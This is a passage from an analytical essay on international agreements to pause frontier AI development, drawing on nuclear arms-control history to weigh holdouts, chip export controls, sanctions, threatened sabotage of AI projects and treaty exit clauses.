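Roughly twelve firms can train near the frontier, and two governments control most of them. If each government could hold back its own firms, the number of independent decisions would fall from twelve to two, and the chance of a mistaken launch would fall from 87% to 29%. Nationwide rules would therefore help a great deal even before any treaty, but they would not bring the risk near zero, because either government could still be wrong.

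Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should share their evidence, defer to a majority vote or demand a higher estimate before they act. In one version of the model, each of four people should launch only if their own estimate exceeds 1 instead of 0. Scientists have shown this kind of restraint. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the risks. They held to the moratorium until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines for the research in February 1975. But the moratorium lasted less than a year and involved a fairly small profession.

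The curse also works in reverse when any one participant can block a project that needs everyone. One permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution that the other fourteen members think is beneficial. A pause on superintelligence has this weakness, since the government with the lowest estimate of the danger may refuse to join. It might refuse in good faith if its own laboratories had seen no sign of the danger.

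The model may exaggerate the problem because it assumes independent errors. Developers read the same papers and watch the same incidents, so their mistakes are partly shared, and a twelfth developer adds less risk than the model implies. Bostrom and colleagues also concede that unilateral action may have done more good than harm in the past. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought that leaking them was wrong.

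Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks that institutions often keep the curse under control. Most cities could afford to cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere, yet he finds it very unlikely that one would start a major project against the wishes of the rest of the world. He argues that the curse is strongest for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and future AI fits all three descriptions. Since then, governments have gained some control over their own AI companies, as the June order against Anthropic showed, but they have no comparable control over each other.

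### Why zero is harder than a few

The reward for breaking an arms limit grows as the limit approaches zero. Suppose two countries are each allowed 1,000 nuclear warheads and one secretly builds another 800. Its rival can still destroy its cities in return, so the extra warheads gain it little. If the limit is zero, the same 800 warheads make it the world's only nuclear power. Actual arms treaties have set limits far above zero. The 2010 New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each.

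Schelling thought a world without nuclear weapons would be unstable, because a dozen countries would still know how to build them and would keep secret plans to do so quickly. In any serious crisis, each would fear that another had already started, and the first to finish could attack its rivals' laboratories or demand surrender.

Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, replied that a handful of bombs can destroy cities but can't easily defeat an army. Countries that had managed to disarm would also have agreed on a swift conventional response to violations, so rearming would be less tempting than Schelling feared. This is a reasonable answer for a small nuclear arsenal but less convincing for AI, because a more capable model can help build its successor, while a few bombs don't make the next ones easier to produce.

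An AI pause would fall between Schelling's two worlds. It would freeze the members at their existing models, so a holdout that went further would have the best AI to itself. But the members would keep their chips and researchers, so they could limit the holdout's lead by resuming training if they noticed its progress in time, although this would also end the pause. Brookings (2012) argues that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons would need clear rules on how major powers could rearm after a violation. A pause would need similar rules on when members could resume training, or each might restart at the first rumour.

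The reward for defecting also depends on whether a government expects to keep control of the AI it builds. A government that feared losing control would be much less tempted to build it first, but one that thought the danger exaggerated would see more to gain than any nuclear weapon offers.

A slowdown is less fragile than a halt when somebody stays out, though it also gives less protection. If members keep improving their models slowly, a holdout that goes faster gains a lead over competitors who are still advancing, somewhat like the country with 1,800 warheads.

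### What a temporary delay is worth

A pause can still be worthwhile even if a holdout eventually defeats it, as long as people use the time for safety research. Suppose that a superintelligence built without any pause would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that each year of safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. A two-year delay would lower the risk to 16.2%, and a five-year delay would lower it to 11.8%.

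This assumes the holdout is as careful as the leaders would have been. MIRI itself warns that under a partial agreement the most responsible developers slow down while reckless ones race ahead. If the holdout's project were one and a half times as risky, the figure after two years would be 24.3%, worse than with no pause. The break-even point is just under four years, and after five years the figure would be 17.7%, a small improvement.

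A shorter delay can make up for less extra carelessness by the holdout. With the same rate of safety progress, a two-year delay is worthwhile if the holdout's project is less than 23% riskier than the leaders' would have been. For a seven-month delay, roughly what an American halt might gain before a Chinese developer caught up, the limit is only 6%. Nobody has measured whether Chinese laboratories are more or less careful than American ones by such a margin. An American halt without China could therefore raise or lower the risk, while a joint halt that left out only countries with few chips would have a good chance of lasting long enough to reduce it.

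## What members can do about a holdout

Since the 1960s, governments have tried rewards, supply cut-offs, sanctions and air strikes on countries they suspected of wanting the bomb, and have sometimes tolerated them. Most of these methods would work better against a small AI holdout than against China.

### Which countries must sign first

Negotiators can deal with holdouts before an agreement starts, by deciding whose ratification it needs. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty names 44 countries that had power or research reactors, and it can't take effect until all of them have ratified it. Thirty years later, it still lacks ratification by nine of them: the United States, China, Russia, Israel, Iran, Egypt, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. India had objected to the rule because it put pressure on a country that had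 already refused to sign, but in practice the rule gave India a veto.

A long list of required countries is risky even if each is very likely to join. If each has a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that two countries both ratify is about 90%, but the chance that 44 all do is only about 10%. The test ban has still had some effect without being in force, because only North Korea has openly tested a bomb since 1998.

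The NPT's rule was looser and let the treaty take effect without France and China. A pause needs a rule in between, which requires the United States and China to join before it starts, because either could defeat it alone, and lets other countries join later.

A rule based on shares of computing power would do this less well. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases used shares of emissions, and it took effect in 2005 without the United States. The United States has about 72% of AI computing power and China has 10%, so the United States and a few partners could reach an 80% threshold without China. A threshold above 90% would require China, but it would also require countries that hold nearly half of the remaining 18%.

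Taiwan is a special problem because it makes most of the chips and China doesn't recognise it as a state. Taiwan could apply the pause's rules through its own export law without signing anything.

### What members can offer

Rewards have delayed nuclear programmes more often than they have ended them. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium reactors in return for two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. The freeze collapsed eight years later, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and nobody ever finished the power reactors.

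Later events have made such promises harder to believe. Ukraine gave up its inherited Soviet weapons in return for assurances about its borders, and Russia invaded it. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and eight years later rebels with NATO air support overthrew Muammar Gaddafi.

Under MIRI's proposal, the coalition would offer countries access to its computing clusters for socially useful work, and would help poorer members with technical advice and the cost of monitoring. It would also pay for former AI developers to move into safer research, which would make them more expensive for a holdout to hire.

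Members could offer a holdout access to advanced chips as a reward for joining. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which a country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. Each chip would have an identity number in a registry, and inspectors would randomly check the chips' locations. In May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment likewise recommended using chips to strike deals with countries that might side with either Washington or Beijing.

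This would probably work on the Gulf states, which want American chips and can't make their own. China would find it much less attractive, because supervised time on somebody else's computers is the kind of dependence it has spent years trying to escape.

### Refusing to sell

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which grew out of the London talks after India's 1974 test, now has 48 member governments. They agree on guidelines by consensus and apply them through their own laws rather than a treaty. Since 1992 they have generally sold reactors and fuel only to countries that accept inspections at all their nuclear sites.

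A supply cut-off can slow a holdout's nuclear program but also make it more self-reliant, as happened in India. India had planned to have 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000 but had under 3,000, partly because foreign suppliers stayed away. It also learned to build its own reactors, and it still tested bombs in 1998.

AI chips should be easier to control than nuclear equipment. Belfield notes that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) points out that American controls depend on Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan hurting their own companies' sales to China.

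The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls have clearly hindered Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the chip embargo, not money. How many months of delay the controls have caused is harder to estimate, since nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without them.

The controls also gave Chinese companies reasons to adapt. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of the weaker chips that Nvidia had made to comply with the first rules, and redesigned much of its software to get more out of them. Chinese chipmakers gained customers who could no longer count on Nvidia. But the Carnegie Endowment argues that China's drive for its own chips began long before the controls, and that Beijing has signalled it will make customers keep using Huawei's products, with foreign chips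 only filling the gaps. If so, lifting the controls would not end the drive.

Events after Washington loosened the rules support this view. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) allowed licences for some advanced chips, as long as shipments of a product to China stayed below half of what American customers received. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (AI Frontiers) cites reports of Chinese orders for more than two million of Nvidia's H200 chips, roughly as much computing power as China's entire stock at the end of 2025. Yet no sale had gone through by May, according to Kerpen's *Air Force One diplomacy could reopen China*. Kerpen opposes export controls but counts China's own policy among the obstacles.

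In November the Commerce Department's export-control office, BIS (2026), tightened the rules again to stop Chinese companies from renting chips overseas that they can't buy. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre now needs a licence for its advanced chips if it provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. Chip imports into five countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand) now need licences, though American companies operating there are mostly exempt.

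Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a study from 2 December, estimates the effects of looser or tighter controls. The table gives its 2030 projections of American computing power as a multiple of what Chinese companies can use, including chips they rent abroad.

| US policy | China's chip production stays weak | China's chip production grows well |
|---|---|---|
| Looser, with regulated renting | 5 times | 3 times |
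| Strictly enforced controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls widen the gap in both columns. But if they also caused Chinese production to succeed, the right comparison would be between the top left and bottom right cells, which are both 5, so the controls would have gained the United States nothing by 2030. That is an extreme case, since China is trying to expand production under either policy.

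The effect in the near term is clearer. Rhodium Group expects strict enforcement to double the gap in 2027 from 6 times to 12. If leading developers keep increasing their training compute about 4.5-fold a year, a doubling is worth

ln 2 / ln 4.5 = 0.46 years,

or five to six months. The measured gap between American and Chinese models is only about half of what compute alone would predict, so three months may be more realistic. Even three extra months would let American companies slow down a little without being overtaken, whether or not China agreed to anything.

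### Sanctions and the threat of throttling

Sanctions have rarely made a determined state give up nuclear weapons. In 2016 and 2017 the UN Security Council banned most of North Korea's main exports and limited its oil imports, but North Korea kept its bombs and built more. Sanctions on Iran worked better for a time. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The limits increased the time it would have needed to make enough enriched uranium for a bomb from two or three months to about a year. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

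The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that this record leaves out the successes. States that depend on American trade or protection usually give up early, or never start, because they expect to be punished. The states that carry on are those least likely to change course under sanctions. By this reasoning, sanctions would be a good deterrent for the Gulf states but a poor one for China.

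MIRI's draft agreement relies heavily on economic pressure. Members would deny non-members chips and the machines that make them, restrict the supply of raw materials to their AI industries and ban imports of their AI services. Visa bans and general trade sanctions could follow. The agreement would bar people and companies in member countries from funding, teaching, equipping or otherwise helping forbidden research anywhere in the world, and researchers who moved to a holdout to do it would risk arrest.

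The draft assumes that China is a member. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) discusses how to get China to join. It argues that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten throttling to obtain a deal that slows both countries.

A threat like this could change China's decision. In the earlier example, a state gains 5 by carrying on while its rival pauses, with a 5% risk of catastrophe, a prize of 10 and a loss of 90. If throttling cut the prize to 4, carrying on would be worth −0.7, and the state would do better to pause. But this works only if China believes the throttling will stop once it joins. If Washington meant to keep the restrictions anyway, China would gain much less by agreeing.

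That is why some critics think export controls make an agreement less likely. A deal needs trust as well as leverage, and Washington imposed its controls to stay ahead, without offering to lift them in return for a mutual pause. By contrast, the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that China is unlikely to make or keep firm commitments on AI safety, and recommends narrow talks combined with maximum pressure.

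The critics are right about the controls so far, but unlike those controls, Salib's proposal includes a way for China to end the pressure. Nobody has yet made China such an offer. AI Frontiers suggests that Washington could make it more believable by selling China enough chips to keep the American lead in computing power at a fixed size, instead of trying for the largest possible lead. Negotiators could write a fixed ratio into an agreement, although China would still be second.

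Washington also has a strong position in chips but a weaker one in general trade, because China can retaliate. In October 2025 China announced export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks the United States agreed to suspend a major export restriction for a year in exchange for China suspending those controls, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. The Reagan Foundation's *Winning the Competition, Not the Negotiation* recounts that President Trump also threatened a 50% tariff on any country that gave Iran military help, then dropped the idea when evidence emerged that China was doing so. After these episodes, China would have reason to doubt a threat to cut its trade until it paused.

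### Attacks on nuclear sites

Governments have attacked nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran. The delays in the table are estimates, and most are disputed.

| Attack | Damage | Delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | Israel destroyed a French-built reactor | Iraq lost the reactor for good | Secret enrichment programme from about 1982 |
| Dair Alzour, Syria, 2007 | Israel destroyed a suspected reactor | Apparently permanent | No known rebuilding |
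| Stuxnet, Iran, 2009–2010 | A computer worm broke about 1,000 centrifuges | Months to two years | Iran replaced them and kept expanding |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed the main sites | A few months to two years in early American estimates | Iran shut inspectors out of those sites |
| Iran, from February 2026 | Further strikes on nuclear sites | Unknown | Inspectors still have no access |

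Osirak is the standard warning against such attacks. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq had no firm weapons programme before the bombing and afterwards began a much larger effort in secret, which inspectors missed until 1991. Syria is a better example in favour of force, since it had only one reactor and soon fell into civil war.

Iran falls somewhere between them. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the June 2025 campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, which Iran had declared but has not let the IAEA inspect. A new war began on 28 February 2026 and damaged nuclear sites again, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Satellite images reported by CNN show repairs at Parchin and Pickaxe Mountain but none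 at Isfahan, Fordow or Natanz (cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war*). President Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike Pickaxe Mountain (Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?*, 2026).

Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing began, and the IAEA can no longer establish where it is or how much remains, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). One bomb takes about 42 kilograms of this uranium, enriched further, which agrees with the estimate of up to ten bombs in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026).

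On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" the inspectors (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*). Iran may also leave the NPT. A senior member of its parliament called withdrawal a serious national demand (Press TV, 2026, *NPT withdrawal a serious national demand in Iran*), and the Russian state agency RIA Novosti reported on 23 November that several bills for leaving were awaiting a decision by the country's leaders. The attacks have wrecked most of Iran's plants but left other governments knowing less about its programme than before.

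Iraq, Syria and Iran were all NPT members when the attacks on them began. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and no comparable attack stopped any of them from arming. A country deciding whether to join an AI pause might conclude that membership offers little protection.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Some strategists want to use the threat of attack to slow AI without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each great power would watch its rivals' AI projects and sabotage any that seemed close to giving its owner a decisive advantage. Because every power would expect this, none would try to gain such an advantage. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

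In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) analyse a similar situation and rate its risk of war as high. They expect the situation to stay stable only while countries can see and damage each other's AI projects. Security at AI companies would have to keep out terrorists but not foreign governments. These conditions may hold today because frontier training needs huge data centres, but they would fail if developers learned to train dangerous models at small or scattered sites.

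Sabotage also requires a harder decision than nuclear deterrence, in which a country retaliates after an attack everybody can see. A government that sabotages an AI project must act before anything has happened, on uncertain evidence about what a model can do.

MIRI's draft turns the idea into steps agreed in advance. Members would first impose sanctions on any country credibly moving towards superintelligence, whether or not it had joined, then launch cyberattacks on its project, and then seize or disable its hardware. They would destroy models or equipment only in extreme cases and would have to limit other damage. Agreeing on these steps is safer than leaving each government to decide alone, but attacking a holdout would still be an act of war against a country that had broken no promise.

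How much time an attack gained would depend on the holdout's supply of chips. A small country that lost its only large cluster and couldn't buy another might never recover, but China could recover quickly. At the production rate Epoch AI estimates for 2026, Huawei could replace all the chips at its Horinger site with about five weeks of output. A trained model would survive the attack if its owner kept a copy elsewhere.

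China could also retaliate with nuclear weapons. In 1964 President Johnson's advisers considered bombing China's nuclear plants and decided against it, even though China had not yet tested a bomb. An attack on a nuclear power does not always lead to nuclear war. Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers at several air bases in June 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But those bombers were a small part of Russia's forces, and Chinese leaders might see an attack on their main AI project as an attempt to keep China permanently weak.

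If a holdout has a 2% chance each year of building an uncontrolled superintelligence, an attack that stops its project for two years removes a risk of about 4%. The attack makes the world safer only if it has less than a 4% chance of starting an equally terrible war. If the yearly chance were 20%, the attack would remove a risk of 36%, and a government might reasonably accept a higher risk of war. Since nobody can measure the risk from the project or the risk of war well, force against a nuclear-armed holdout would probably be a mistake except in a clear emergency.

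### Excusing friends

Governments have often excused a nuclear holdout because they needed it for something else. The United States did so with Israel from 1969 and with Pakistan in the 1980s. India got the most generous treatment. In 2008 the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to let its members sell India reactors and fuel, even though India kept its nuclear weapons and stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States did this largely because it wanted a strong partner against China.

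Something similar has begun with AI chips. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment recommended better access for major American partners, naming Poland and two nuclear holdouts, India and Israel. The UAE won its exemption from chip licences mostly for strategic reasons.

Washington would therefore probably excuse the Gulf states for running large data centres, and perhaps for refusing some inspections. It would have less reason to excuse them for training frontier models, because American companies would be under a cap and would complain loudly about a competitor in Abu Dhabi that wasn't. China would object too, because a Gulf cluster full of American chips and run by OpenAI would look like an American way around the pause. But Beijing might also excuse a friendly state, and Axios notes that the Gulf states are close to China too and have little reason to choose between the two powers.

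If a holdout lacks the chips for a dangerous model, members could tolerate it and would need to do little more than monitor it. MIRI warns that the expense of monitoring could still discourage small countries from joining early, when few members share it.

### Leaving the pause

If none of this stops a holdout, members will want to be free to resume training. Finke recommends that an agreement let a member leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. That is fairly short, since about 72% of the 86 international agreements in one earlier study had notice periods at least as long.

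The figure comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement was far behind but has now bought enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit. Building a data centre for them could take as little as four months. If the notice period is also four months, a member that gives notice when construction begins is free to train again by the time the site opens. With a twelve-month notice period, the outsider could have an eight-month head start.

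The rule depends on members noticing the construction at once. If they took two months to notice, they would be bound for two months after the site opened. The rule also doesn't cover a holdout that puts new chips into an existing building. Finke assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's chip purchases. Good supply controls would make a longer notice period safer.

An agreement without an exit clause might not keep members from leaving either. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state withdraw after a fundamental and unforeseen change in the circumstances on which its consent depended. Finke thinks a non-member's realistic chance of overtaking the members could be such a change.

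MIRI's draft makes leaving much harder. A departing state would have twelve months to help disable its large chip clusters and anything else it could use to build superintelligence. It would still face sanctions or sabotage if it raced to build superintelligence afterward. This would prevent a country from using its membership to prepare, as North Korea did under the NPT. But the United States and China are unlikely to sign an agreement that they could leave only by giving up their best hardware. Finke warns that a state that can't leave legally may cheat instead.

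The draft treaty has a milder way to respond to a holdout's progress. If waiting would be dangerous, its technical body could immediately change the limits on training, cluster size and research, unless the executive council objected. If better methods let an outsider do more with fewer chips, members could then tighten their own rules without reopening the treaty, though this would not make the outsider stop.

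Four months' notice would protect the other members less if the United States or China left. Either could spend those months preparing in its existing data centres and start a large training run the day its notice expired. The other would at least have the same four months to get ready.
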